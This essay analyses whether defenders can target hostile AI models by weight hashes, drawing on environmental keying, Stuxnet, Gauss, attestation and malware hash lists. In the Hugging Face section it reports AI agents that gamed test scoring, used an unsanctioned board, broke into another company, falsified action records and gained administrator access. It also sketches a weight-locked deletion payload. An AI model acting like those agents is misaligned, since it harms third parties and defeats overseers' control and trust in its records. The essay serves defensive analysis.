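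*Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* (Riordan and Schneier, 1998) proposes a way to hide a program's purpose from people who capture it. The paper is about mobile agents, programs that travel between computers to do a job. Anyone whose computer receives such a program can read it, because software is "completely and trivially observable". An inventor who sends a program to search a patent database therefore reveals the invention to whoever runs the database.

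Under their proposal, the program carries encrypted instructions but not the key, which it has to generate from something in its surroundings, such as a passage of text or the name of a machine on the local network. In one example, an inventor wants to know whether anyone has patented a smoke detector with a snooze alarm. The program tries phrases from a patent database, and only a phrase that describes the invention unlocks the instruction to report back. The database's owner can learn the idea only if the database already contains it.

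The US research organisation MITRE catalogues attackers' methods. Its *Environmental Keying* entry classes the technique as a cryptographic kind of execution guardrail. According to its *Execution Guardrails* entry, attackers use such guardrails to ensure that a payload (the part of a program that does the harm) runs only against an intended target, and to reduce collateral damage.

A simple guardrail is a test in the program's code, such as one that stops the program if the computer's network address is wrong. Anyone who captures the program can edit out the test. The removal program in the first section had this weakness. With environmental keying, removing the test achieves nothing, because the payload remains unreadable without the key.

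The lock is still weak if its key is easy to guess, because an analyst who can list the likely environments can have a computer try them all. Anyone who has both the program and the environment that opens it can also read everything inside. Riordan and Schneier acknowledge this but say it is often not a problem. That is true for an inventor whose idea stays secret until someone else has the same idea, but the problem is more serious for a defender who wants to keep a harmful payload out of other people's hands.

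### Stuxnet's narrow effect and wide spread

Stuxnet is a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant by making them spin too fast, while showing the plant's operators normal readings. Press reports attribute it to US and Israeli intelligence.

Stuxnet checked each computer it reached for the controllers, frequency converters and equipment layout of its target plant, and withheld its payload if they did not match. Langner, the German control-systems specialist who worked out much of the attack, concludes in his *Stuxnet analysis* that it was aimed at one specific target. The only destruction it is known to have caused was at Natanz.

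The worm itself spread much further. MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011) reports that the security company Symantec had counted more than 100,000 infected computers worldwide by the end of September 2010, over 60,000 of them in Iran. Stuxnet recorded the time and some system details at each infection, and Symantec used these records to trace 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran that the worm had attacked between June 2009 and May 2010.

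The Register (2010) reported quite different figures from another company, Kaspersky Lab, which counted 86,000 affected systems in India and 34,000 in Indonesia, both well above Kaspersky's figure for Iran. The companies evidently measured different things, but both found infections far from Natanz. Chevron, the US oil company, said in 2012 that Stuxnet had reached its systems in 2010 without damaging them.

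Some of this spread was necessary to the attack. The centrifuges' control computers had no internet connection, so without an insider's help the worm had to reach them on something like a USB stick, and its makers could not know which one. They did set some limits, such as having the copy on a removable drive delete itself after infecting three computers.

An infection that does no damage still leaves its victim with cleanup work. The usual advice after any break-in is to wipe the disk and reinstall everything, because it is hard to be sure what an intruder has done. Someone who found Stuxnet on an office computer in Jakarta had good reason to do this, even though the payload would never have run there.

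Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin compare Stuxnet with other attacks in *Limiting the Undesired Impact of Cyber Weapons* (2017). In August 2012, Shamoon erased the disks of infected computers across the oil company Saudi Aramco, but it spread through shared network drives, which kept it inside the company. In the attack on Sony that the article attributes to North Korea, people chose which systems to break into, so the attackers needed neither a lock nor a self-spreading program to stay on target.

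A lock like Stuxnet's limits only what the program does once it reaches a machine. Attackers need separate measures to limit where it goes, such as confining it to one company's drives, as with Shamoon, or choosing machines by hand, as the Sony attackers did.

### Gauss's unopened payload

Langner's team worked out what Stuxnet was for by reading its payload. Nobody outside the group that made Gauss is known to have read all of it. In August 2012, Kaspersky Lab (2012) described Gauss as a state-sponsored espionage program, found through its similarities to an earlier program called Flame. The company had recorded more than 2,500 infections since late May, most of them in the Middle East.

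Much of Gauss worked without such a lock, collecting browser passwords, online banking logins and details of the computers it infected. But one part, which travelled on USB sticks, was encrypted. When someone plugged an infected stick into a vulnerable computer, Gauss tried to make a key from that computer's configuration. It used, among other things, the name of an installed program's folder, which had to begin with a character from an extended set such as Arabic or Hebrew.

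Kaspersky Lab could not decrypt this part and publicly asked cryptographers and mathematicians for help. Its chief security expert said the payload was large enough to hold code for sabotage, though he did not know what it contained. Apparently, no one has publicly reported decrypting it since.

Decrypting the payload might not identify its target. Kaspersky's Schouwenberg said in Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* that cracking it would not directly reveal which configuration it needed. Researchers might learn the configuration only from a confirmed activation.

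Outsiders cannot check how narrow the lock is. It might open on a single computer, or on every computer with the same software installed in the same way. If a defender released a similarly locked weapon against an AI model, owners of other models would have to trust the defender's claim that it could not affect them. Naming the target could reassure them, but it would also warn the target's owner, who could then change the model.

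Gauss also shows that one part of a program can be narrowly targeted while another is not. Its locked part may have been meant for one system, while the rest stole passwords from a much larger number of people. The security researcher Dave Aitel objected to an early draft of Bellovin, Landau and Lin's article partly on related grounds. In *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons*, Aitel (2016) argued that using "cyber weapon" for both spying and attack causes problems throughout the draft. The published article uses separate terms for the two, but still treats both as things a weapon's payload might do.

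### What a precise attack has to know

Bellovin, Landau and Lin set two conditions for using a cyber weapon discriminately. Its user must be able to direct it against explicitly designated targets, and it must minimise significant harm to everyone else. They conclude that cyber weapons can meet both conditions, but only with good technical design and a great deal of prior intelligence.

To meet the first condition, the attacker needs a description that fits only the target. A network address may be enough to reach the right place, but the program must then compare its surroundings with details the attacker collected in advance. More details are better, and the ideal one is the serial number of a component that the program can read directly.

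The National Academies' *Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics of U.S. Cyberattack Capabilities* also states that a successful cyberattack usually requires more intelligence than an attack with bombs or other physical weapons. Attackers may have to collect it more than once. Stuxnet's controllers produced several versions, which let them use new information about the plant and adapt to changes in it.

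The second condition is harder to check from inside the target's machine. If a foreign ministry's mail server also carried the health ministry's mail, a lock keyed to that server would open on the right machine, but the attack would still cut off the health ministry. The same could happen if a hospital depended on a hosting company's copy of Tansy, because matching the weights doesn't show who is using them.

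A restriction can also fail outright. CCDCOE's *Scenario 28*, a legal exercise from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, describes a fictional state that attacks a military command system with self-spreading malware. Its operators know that civilian computers have the same vulnerability, so they build in a restriction meant to stop the malware from activating on them. They still expect a moderate likelihood that it will spread and affect civilian computers in two countries in the same way. Because the case is invented, it cannot show how often restrictions fail, but its legal analysis does not assume that a built-in restriction will work.

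Natanz was unusually well suited to a lock. Few other sites, if any, had the same equipment in the same arrangement, and Iran could not have rearranged a working plant every few minutes. The centrifuges that helped identify the plant were also what the attackers wanted to stop. An AI model's weights are much easier to change, and a popular model has copies in many places.

### A payload locked to Tansy's weights

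Suppose a defender wants to destroy the copies that the "Swift Assistant" instance made of itself when it escaped. The defender writes a program that deletes model files, and encrypts the deletion code so that only Tansy's exact published weights can decrypt it. The program tries to decrypt the code with the weights of every model it finds.

| What the program finds | Does the payload open? |
|---|---|
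| An escaped copy, unaltered | Yes |
| An escaped copy with one bit changed | No |
| The university's download | Yes |
| The hosting company's legitimate copy | Yes |
| Published Tansy with an adapter beside it | Yes |
| The student's four-bit version | No |
| An unrelated model | No |

The lock performs best in the last row. Accidental matches between full SHA-256 hashes are so improbable that the defender can ignore them. But the lock opens for everyone who holds the same file, including people who have done nothing wrong, and an escaped copy can avoid it by changing a single bit. Loosening the lock to catch altered copies would also open it for a larger number of harmless derivatives.

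The program also has to read the weights before it can try the lock. Bellovin, Landau and Lin divide a cyber weapon into a penetration component, which gains access to a system, and a payload. This kind of lock restricts only the payload. The penetration component has to work before the program knows which model is on the machine, so it must be able to break into a bank's or hospital's server as well as the escaped model's.

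This weakens the hope that a lock could make Vermeer's hunter/killer AI both strong and safe. Much of the hunter's strength would lie in breaking into unfamiliar systems and adapting to an opponent's moves, and it would have to do both before any lock opened. Deleting files is easier, so a hunter with those abilities could probably write its own unlocked deletion program.

The lock also wouldn't keep Tansy's payload secret for long. The university and anyone else with an internet connection either have the weights that open it or can get them. An analyst who did not know the target could try the most popular models in turn. If the 2,875 much-downloaded models that Longpre and colleagues counted were all the size of Tansy, an ordinary processor could hash them in about 38 hours. There is no comparable public catalogue of the configurations that might open Gauss.

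A payload locked to stolen, unreleased weights would be harder for outsiders to unlock than one locked to public weights, because only the developer and the thief would have the files. Fewer legitimate copies would exist, though the developer would still have some. However, the thief could unlock and study the payload, and could also alter the stolen files so that it no longer unlocks.

### The locked copy and the maker's original

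Only the encrypted copy of the defender's program is limited to harming Tansy. The defender had to write a working deletion program before locking it, and anyone with the unlocked version, including the defender, can encrypt another copy with a different model's weights. This would take far less effort than writing the program did.

A defender could reply that the released copy stays locked even if its maker changes their mind, whereas a new government could cancel a rule of use overnight. The government could not make a copy locked to Tansy's weights open on another model, and a thief who steals only that copy cannot redirect it without first opening it. The lock therefore adds some protection beyond a rule of use if the main danger is misuse of copies already in circulation.

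The same permanence can do harm, because the released program will still open for the university even if the defender later learns that the escaped copies have all changed their weights. Riordan and Schneier describe keys that a trusted server supplies only before a set date, which would let a lock expire. The program would then depend on reaching the server, and its operator would have to be trustworthy.

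The protection against thieves also ends once somebody opens the payload. When it opens on an escaped copy's machine, whoever controls that machine may be able to record the decrypted program and use it against any target. If Tansy's weights are published, a thief can simply download Tansy and use it to open the payload.

The maker could try to limit itself to the one target by destroying the unlocked original. But outsiders would struggle to confirm that no backup survived, and the people who wrote the program would still know how to write another. Bellovin, Landau and Lin point out that knowing an attack technique works can help others reproduce it. After Stuxnet, someone clearly not from the same group produced IRONGATE, which appears to reuse several of Stuxnet's techniques.

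Some capabilities are narrow even without a lock, because their effect depends on something specific to the target. Stuxnet's payload was partly like this, since its commands were written for a particular arrangement of centrifuges. They would do nothing to an ordinary office computer, and adapting the attack to a dam would have required new engineering knowledge. Deleting a file, by contrast, works much the same way whatever the file contains.

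The equivalent for an AI model would be an input that disrupts Tansy's calculations but no other model's. The restriction would then be part of the capability itself, so its maker could not redirect it by changing a key and would have to find a new weakness in another model. The input would probably still work after someone edited Tansy's metadata or reordered its hidden units. But it might also affect the student's and the insurer's versions, and its maker could not test every other model to confirm that it affected none of them.

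## Why a model's identity does not show whether it is hostile

Even if a defender knew the weight hash of every running model, and no operator could change or hide one, the defender would still have to decide which machines to act against. A hash identifies the file a machine is running, which helps with that decision only if harm correlates with which file is running. Whether it does depends on what "hostile" means.

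### Disposition, conduct and purpose

People call an AI system hostile for three reasons. Training may have given the weights a tendency to cause harm in some situations. A running instance may act harmfully, whatever the cause. Or the operator may have a harmful purpose, even if the instance's instructions don't reveal it.

Any of these can occur without the others, as four invented cases show:

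| Case | Disposition of the weights | Conduct of the instance | Purpose of the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster has Tansy write polite reminders for invoices that nobody owes | Ordinary | Looks harmless | Hostile |
| Hidden text on a web page leads a "Swift Assistant" instance to email out a customer's records | Ordinary | Hostile | Harmless |
| A bank pays a tester to attack its own systems with Tansy | Ordinary | Looks hostile, but the bank agreed to it | Harmless |
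| A school checks spelling with a model that someone trained to sabotage one company's software | Hostile | Harmless | Harmless |

The fraudster, the hosting company and the tester all run the published Tansy file, so a scanner would report the same hash for all three. Only the school's model has a hash that could raise suspicion, and that model is doing no harm at the school.

A weight hash identifies only the weights, so at most it can help show a model's disposition, and only after somebody has examined the weights, found the disposition and recorded it with the hash. The finding then applies to every exact copy, so if one laboratory finds hidden sabotage behaviour, anyone with the same file can look up the hash and learn about it without repeating the work.

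A disposition also makes harm more likely in some circumstances than in others. The chance that an instance causes harm can be written as

P(harm | w, c),

where w is the weights and c is everything else that affects the instance: its instructions, tools, safeguards and incoming messages. A hash identifies w and leaves c open. If the probability stayed close to 1 for some weights whatever the circumstances, a hash of those weights would be an excellent guide to harmful conduct. If it varies widely with c, the hash is a poor guide.

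### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident gives some evidence about how much circumstances matter. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied free use of its models and could redact non-public information.

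OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI was measuring its models' abilities and had not asked for an attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents seem to have been looking for a way to pass their own tests. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' attempts. The investigators did not have time to check this closely. If the classifications are roughly right, the harmful conduct did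 not come from a wish to harm Hugging Face.

About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. About 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. A blocklist entry for Sol's weights would therefore match some of the attackers, the Sol agents in the same tests that never found the board, and customers doing ordinary work. This assumes that the test agents and the customers had identical weights, which a shared name does not guarantee.

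The investigators also used GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol agents read the transcripts and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, using about $400,000 worth of credits. Sol's cyber classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous hacking requests, initially interfered with this work, so OpenAI let the investigators use the model without them. The Sol agents in the attack had also run without these classifiers, so the same model with the same safeguard switched off had both attacked a company and helped investigate the attack.

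Blocking Sol everywhere would have stopped this work, which the investigators say they could not have done in the time available without AI. They still did not consider Sol trustworthy. It made errors that they missed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not notice Sol lying in its analysis, but they could not rule it out.

### How much circumstances explain

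About 500 agents used the board and never joined the attack. Most of them had probably stopped running before it started or arrived after it had died down, so their absence does not show that they were better disposed than the 700 that joined. Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it started. Over 90% of them joined quickly, though some may have taken part only briefly. At most about 50 of the 500 non-participants were therefore in this group.

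Refusals were rare. One agent judged the activity malicious and did not take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. Both were probably running the same weights as hundreds of agents that showed no such restraint.

The task an agent received also mattered. Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the specified flaw cannot produce the required result. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part, and neither the task nor the budget changes a model's weights.

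After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models break into systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the same weights ran with OpenAI's production system prompt (its standing instructions) and production harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) instead of in the bare test set-up. The reduction may be smaller in some cases, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in this result. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the safeguards, but they think the cyber classifiers would probably have blocked many of the attackers' actions.

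The weights mattered too. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the internal model and found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks as training went on. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents also became much more common. Training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour because it led to the right answer. This is evidence of a disposition in the weights, and a warning about it could be attached to a hash of those weights.

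The two models may also have differed in how readily they joined. Sol accounts for about 10% (122 of 1,196) of the transcripts that the investigators obtained by searching for use of the board, but only about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol agents may have been more reluctant, or they may have been on the board at different times. Nobody can calculate the rate at which each model's agents joined without knowing how many OpenAI launched on each model, and OpenAI redacted some of the launch figures.

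Differences between models cannot distinguish attackers from other agents running the same model. The investigators identified the 700 by searching the transcripts for signs of the attack. They needed OpenAI's records, which were imperfect. At least 96 transcripts contained small tests in which agents had falsified the record of their own actions. Still, the investigators could identify particular instances from evidence of their conduct.

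### Shutting down the internal model

OpenAI did use the internal model's identity to act against it. By July 23 it had shut down work using this family of models and locked down the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. It also moved the affected checkpoints (saved versions of a model) to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. By August, according to OpenAI, its researchers could no longer query the model, and Wijk and colleagues could not test it.

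OpenAI could shut the model down because it held the weights, had the authority and access to deactivate every copy it found, and could identify the derivatives from its own records. Few bystanders lost anything because only a small number of OpenAI staff used the model. Even so, OpenAI did not find another, little-used checkpoint from the same family until July 29. The developer of an open-weight model such as Tansy has no such control over other people's copies.

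OpenAI handled GPT-5.6 Sol differently, and the investigators were still using it in August. OpenAI also stopped ExploitGym and cut off the test machines' network access. These measures worked on all its test agents, regardless of which model they used. That mattered because on July 19, agents running a third internal model had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure, using material that earlier agents had left behind. A blocklist of the two models in the Hugging Face attack would not have included that third model.

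### A worked example of targeting by hash

A correct hash match can be a very poor test of hostility. Suppose 100,000 instances are running a file on a defender's blocklist, and 20 of them are hostile, meaning that they are attacking other people's systems. Another 30 hostile instances are running files that are not on the list. If the defender stops every instance whose hash matches, all the matches are correct, but the defender stops 99,980 instances that are not hostile and misses 30 of the 50 that are.

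The defender stops 20 hostile instances and 99,980 harmless ones. The share of stopped instances that were hostile, called precision, is

20 / 100,000 = 0.02%.

The share of hostile instances that the defender stopped, called recall, is

20 / (20 + 30) = 40%.

A better scanner would not improve either figure, because the scanner has made no mistakes.

The hash may still carry some information about conduct. Suppose there are a million instances, including the 50 hostile ones. An instance picked at random has a 0.005% chance of being hostile, and one with a listed hash has a 0.02% chance, four times as high. That might justify a closer look, but 4,999 of every 5,000 instances with a listed hash are still harmless.

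Now suppose the defender also has a test of conduct, such as a program that examines network traffic. It detects 90% of hostile instances and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, whatever file they run. The defender could use the hash, the conduct test, or both:

| Rule for stopping an instance | Hostile instances stopped | Harmless instances stopped | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed hash | 20 | 99,980 | 0.02% | 40% |
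| Fails the conduct test | 45 | About 10,000 | 0.4% | 90% |
| Listed hash and fails the conduct test | 18 | About 1,000 | 1.8% | 36% |

Requiring a hash match as well as the conduct test gives the highest precision, but it excludes more than half of the hostile instances before the conduct test begins. Even then, the defender stops about 56 harmless instances for each hostile one. That might be tolerable if stopping an instance means pausing it for ten minutes, but not if it means deleting the weights.

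How well a hash match indicates hostility depends heavily on who else runs the listed file. If a criminal group trains its own model and runs it on 40 machines that nobody else uses, a match is close to proof of a hostile purpose. If someone then publishes the file and others download it, a match becomes weaker evidence, even though the model's weights and disposition have not changed.

### Attesting a property instead of an identity

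The defender in this example cares about what the instances do, and uses the hash only as a substitute. Sadeghi and Stüble made a similar complaint about hardware attestation in their 2004 paper *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*. They argued that someone who checks a computer remotely rarely cares which exact software it runs. The checker wants to know whether the computer has some property, meaning an aspect of its behaviour that meets a requirement. One of their examples is strict separation between running programs.

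They saw several drawbacks in ordinary attestation, which reports hashes of the loaded software. Nobody can analyse every operating system at every update, so a company would accept a few mainstream configurations and refuse the rest. A film distributor might in effect shut out Linux users even if their computers protected its films equally well. A routine update also changes the hashes, even if it doesn't affect the property that matters.

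Poritz, Schunter and colleagues at IBM's Zurich laboratory reached much the same position in *Property Attestation* (2004). They point out that a verifier who relies on hashes has to know every acceptable hash for every combination of components it may meet. A computer with ten components, each with five acceptable versions, would have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, acceptable combinations. They accept that hashes work well in a company network where every machine has one of a few standard configurations.

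Sadeghi and Stüble first describe an ideal chip that could examine a computer's configuration and work out its properties. They then concede that in practice it is "difficult, if not impossible" to determine or compare such properties. Their realistic version relies on a trusted third party:

1. The third party examines a configuration S and concludes that it has property P.
2. It signs a certificate that links S to P.
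3. A verifier asks a computer to show that it has P, and sends a fresh random number.
4. The computer's security chip checks the third party's signature and confirms that the certificate names both P and the configuration the chip has measured.
5. The chip signs a statement containing P and the random number, but not S.

The verifier learns that the computer has the property without learning which software it runs. If this worked for AI models, the insurance company could show that it was running an approved model without revealing that the model came from Tansy.

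The same privacy would prevent a defender from targeting one model. Sadeghi and Stüble require "non-discrimination", meaning that a verifier should not be able to favor particular configurations or learn which one a computer has. A defender who receives only the statement "has property P" cannot tell Tansy from any other model certified to have that property.

### Certificates as a list of examined models

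The chip in this scheme checks only that a certificate exists for the hash it has measured, not whether the configuration has the property. The third party's certificates therefore amount to an allowlist. In one version of the proposal, the third party publishes an explicit list of all configurations with property P, and each computer proves that its own configuration is on the list without revealing which one it is. Sadeghi and Stüble add that the third party should ideally keep the list secret, because a verifier could otherwise reject any list that included a configuration it disliked.

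A certificate for the published Tansy model would not cover its derivatives, so each would need its own examination. If one person took a week to examine a model, keeping up with Qwen derivatives alone, at roughly 200 new ones a day, would require 1,400 people.

The third party would also have to decide what a configuration includes. OpenAI's experiments suggest that a certificate for the weights alone would be misleading, because the system prompt and harness could change the rate of harmful behaviour a hundredfold. If the certificate covered those as well, every new system prompt would require a new certificate, so a thousand models with a hundred system prompts each would need 100,000 certificates. The certificates would still not cover messages that arrive later, such as the requests on the agents' message board.

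Certification also requires a way to establish the property. For an operating system, an examiner can read the code that separates one program from another. A model's weights are billions of numbers with no such readable instructions, so the examiner would rely mainly on tests. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the examiner can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about

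3 / n.

After 10,000 clean tests, the rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.03%. At that rate, a model that answered 100 million requests a day might produce 30,000 harmful answers. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Testing agents only on solvable tasks would probably have revealed little about how they behaved on ExploitGym's impossible ones.

Sadeghi and Stüble note that the third party must be able to revoke a certificate when somebody finds a flaw that undermines the property it certifies. If Sol had held a certificate for staying within its assigned task, the July attack would have been a good reason to revoke it. Revocation would have affected every customer using the certified weights, including those whose instances had stayed within their tasks.

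### What Rice's theorem and Cohen's result rule out

Two results in computer science show that no program can do this examination for software in general and always get the answer right. Such a program would save much of the work.

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published the broader result in 1953. Rice's theorem states that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given property of behavior, meaning the output it gives for each input rather than how its code is written. The theorem applies to any such property that some programs have and others lack.

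The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's earlier proof that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually finish. Suppose we had a perfect checker for whether a program ever deletes a user's files. To find out whether some harmless calculation A ever finishes, we could write a program B that runs A and then deletes the files. B deletes the files only if A finishes, so running the checker on B would reveal whether A finishes. Turing proved that no program can do this for every A, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

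The theorem does not apply to hashes, because they concern the text of a program. Any computer can determine whether a file has a listed hash, however complicated the program. Identity is easy to check because the check does not depend on what the program will do, which is also why identity is a poor guide to behaviour.

Fred Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987) applies a similar argument to programs that spread by copying themselves into other programs. Suppose a detector D always determines correctly whether a program spreads. Cohen describes a program that runs D on itself and then does the opposite of what D predicts, so D is wrong about that program. Cohen also showed that no program can always recognise evolved versions of a known virus.

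It is harder to determine whether a program is hostile than whether it spreads by copying itself, which is a definite fact about its behaviour. Sending a thousand emails may be a crime or a legitimate way to distribute a newsletter, depending on the operator's purpose and on who agreed to receive them. Even a perfect prediction of the program's output would not show which it was.

### Checks that remain possible

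Both results rule out a checker that handles every program, always finishes and never makes a mistake. Designers can still build useful checks if they give up at least one of these requirements.

A conservative checker may return "unknown". For example, it could approve only programs that contain no instructions for deleting files or sending data. It would never approve a program that deletes files, but it would fail to approve many harmless ones. A defender choosing targets needs to avoid acting against harmless programs, and so would act only on those the checker had shown to be harmful. That would protect bystanders but miss every hostile program whose behaviour the checker could not establish.

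Another way is to limit which programs the checker must handle. For any fixed list of files, there is a table of correct answers that the checker can easily look up. A list of certified configurations works like this, so undecidability does not prevent it. Somebody still has to find the right answer for each entry, and the table does not cover new files.

With proof-carrying code, a program's author supplies a mathematical proof that it has some property, and the recipient's computer checks the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one. Sadeghi and Stüble suggest that this might eventually let a chip determine "some specific properties" for itself. The property would need an exact definition, though, and they observe that even the companies demanding security properties could not define them formally. Nobody has such a definition for "not hostile", although one could be written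 for a narrower property such as "never writes outside its own folder".

Rice's theorem does not directly apply to a language model by itself. Tansy performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token and accepts a limited amount of text. In principle, somebody could try every possible input and record the results. But if there are 100,000 possible tokens, the number of different prompts that are 1,000 tokens long is

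100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰,

so nobody could ever finish. An agent can also write programs and run them. Predicting everything those programs might do brings back the general problem that Rice and Cohen described.

A defender can often avoid making the prediction. An instance without access to email cannot send any, whatever its weights or instructions. If it does have access, another program can inspect each message before it goes out. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has an optional system like this called auto-review, in which a second model examines actions that need extra permissions and either blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the Hugging Face attack transcripts it tested.

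Auto-review evaluates one proposed action at a time, whichever weights produced it, so it can respond to harmful conduct by a model that nobody has listed. But it can make mistakes, and it protects only systems whose operators have installed it. The hosting company could place such a reviewer between "Swift Assistant" and its email account, but a criminal running Tansy on a private server would leave it out.

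## The argument that identity lists reach only known adversaries

A program that reviews each action can stop a model that nobody has ever heard of. A list of identifiers cannot do this, according to an argument with three premises:

1. A match shows only that an item is on the list.
2. An item gets onto the list only after someone has found it and judged it hostile by other means.
3. A new or altered model is not on the list.

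If all three hold, a defender with a list can reach only adversaries who are already known and have not changed. Whoever compiles the list judges who is hostile, and checking a file against the list adds nothing to that judgement.

Each premise has exceptions. Defenders can also try to get around the third premise by listing identifiers faster, recognising models related to a listed one, acting against everything not on an allowlist, or listing the people behind the models.

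### How an item gets onto a list

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity, maintains a list of hashes of images and videos that show child sexual abuse. At the end of 2025 it held 3,224,085 hashes. Assessors look at every item the charity's analysts find, and IWF's software creates a hash once they class it as criminal. In 2025 they assessed 514,831 items and added 317,101 to the list. Subscribing companies can check uploads against the list and block a match without anyone looking at the image again.

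The best objection to the first premise is that a match on this list gives a company substantial information, because it shows that a trained person has already examined the same item. A company that relies on a well-kept list benefits from the compiler's evidence, but it also inherits any mistakes the compiler made and cannot detect them from the hash.

Sometimes whoever compiles the list also needs evidence from outside the item. IWF's assessors cannot always tell from an image whether an older teenager is under 18, so they use police records of identified victims.

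The list doesn't help with an image that nobody has assessed. For new images, companies can use a classifier, a program that estimates from the content whether an image shows abuse. Thorn, a US non-profit, makes one. A classifier can miss abuse or flag harmless images, so a person normally has to check what it flags. Once someone has confirmed that an image shows abuse, its hash can be added to the list so that others don't have to check it again.

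Lists differ depending on who compiles them. UK law prohibits some drawings and computer-generated images that are legal in many other countries, and IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists* describes a separate list for web pages that carry them. Commercial lists of attackers' tools and addresses also differ. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites a comparison by Bouwman and colleagues, who had full access to two leading paid services. The two services' lists overlapped by only 2.5% to 4.0% for the attackers they tracked. The companies may have seen different attacks, but a customer of one would still have missed nearly everything on the other's list.

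The second premise is too strong, because a list-keeper can add a file that has done no harm. A laboratory might test a new model, discover that it sabotages software, and list it before anyone uses it. List-keepers can hash standard conversions before anyone publishes them, and a developer can list its own unreleased weights without judging them hostile. But in each case someone had the file, or knew exactly how to make it, and had a reason for listing it that did not come from the hash.

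A judgement about an image also applies more widely than a judgement about a model. Sharing an abuse image is a crime whoever uploads it, so the assessor's decision holds for the next copy. But an attack by one instance of Tansy doesn't reliably show that another instance will attack.

### How often the same malware appears twice

Security companies have collected hashes of malicious programs for decades, and their records show how often a listed file turns up again. Verizon's *2016 Data Breach Investigations Report* pooled 40 million malware records from several companies. Of almost 3.8 million different hashes, about 20,000, or 0.5%, appeared at more than one organisation. In one of the larger datasets, 99% of hashes were last seen within 58 seconds of their first sighting. Most appeared only once, which counts as a gap of zero however long the file stayed in use, so the 58 seconds probably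 understates how long these files lasted.

The security specialist David Bianco published the Pyramid of Pain in 2013, which ranks clues to an attack by how much trouble attackers have when defenders act on them. Attackers' habitual methods are at the top, because changing them means learning to work differently. Hashes are at the bottom. Bianco considered them useless for detecting attacks and left them out of the original version, but added them almost a year later because people kept asking where they belonged.

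In *Stop Using Hashes for Detection (and When You Should Use Them)* (2022), Bianco tested this opinion with data from VirusTotal, a service that runs suspicious files through many antivirus products. The sample was 11.3 million files that users submitted in 2021 and that at least five products flagged. Of these files, 91.81% had only one submitter each, and 0.33% had more than ten. Bianco treats each user as a separate organisation, which is only roughly true.

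These percentages count files, so a file that reached a thousand organisations counts the same as one that reached a single organisation. Counting encounters is a fairer test of hash lists. Bianco's table implies at least 13.1 million encounters, each pairing a file with a submitter. In at least 1.8 million, or 14%, somebody else had submitted the file earlier. A list that everyone shared instantly could have matched those encounters, but it would have missed most of the rest.

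More recent figures concern antivirus signatures, which are patterns that many versions of a program can share, so they match more than exact hashes do. WatchGuard (2026), a security company, reported in February that 23% of the malware its products detected had evaded signature-based detection, so signatures caught about three-quarters of it. The share that evades signatures varies widely, however. Channel Insider's *WatchGuard Report Finds 94% Increase in Network Malware* gives 20% for one quarter and 53% for the next. WatchGuard also sells products that detect malware in other ways, and its figures exclude malware that all its products missed.

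Identical copies of AI models probably turn up far more often than identical copies of malware, because malware authors deliberately produce new versions, while most people who download a popular model have no reason to alter it. A hash list would therefore match models much more often than malware, but nearly all of the matches would be with ordinary users. A hostile operator could still avoid a match by changing the model's hash, which takes almost no effort.

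### Listing identifiers faster

Speed can make up for short-lived identifiers to some extent. Suppose a hostile group uses a file at a steady rate for T days, and defenders list its hash L days after the group first uses it. They miss the first L days and can catch the rest, so the share of use they catch is

(T − L) / T,

or zero if T is shorter than L.

| Lifetime of the identifier (T) | Listing delay (L) | Share of use caught |
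|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2 days | 93% |
| 30 days | 1 day | 97% |
| 3 days | 2 days | 33% |
| 1 day | 2 days | 0% |
| 58 seconds | 6 seconds | 90% |

Halving the delay gains little for a file that lasts 30 days, and no human could judge a file that lasts 58 seconds in time.

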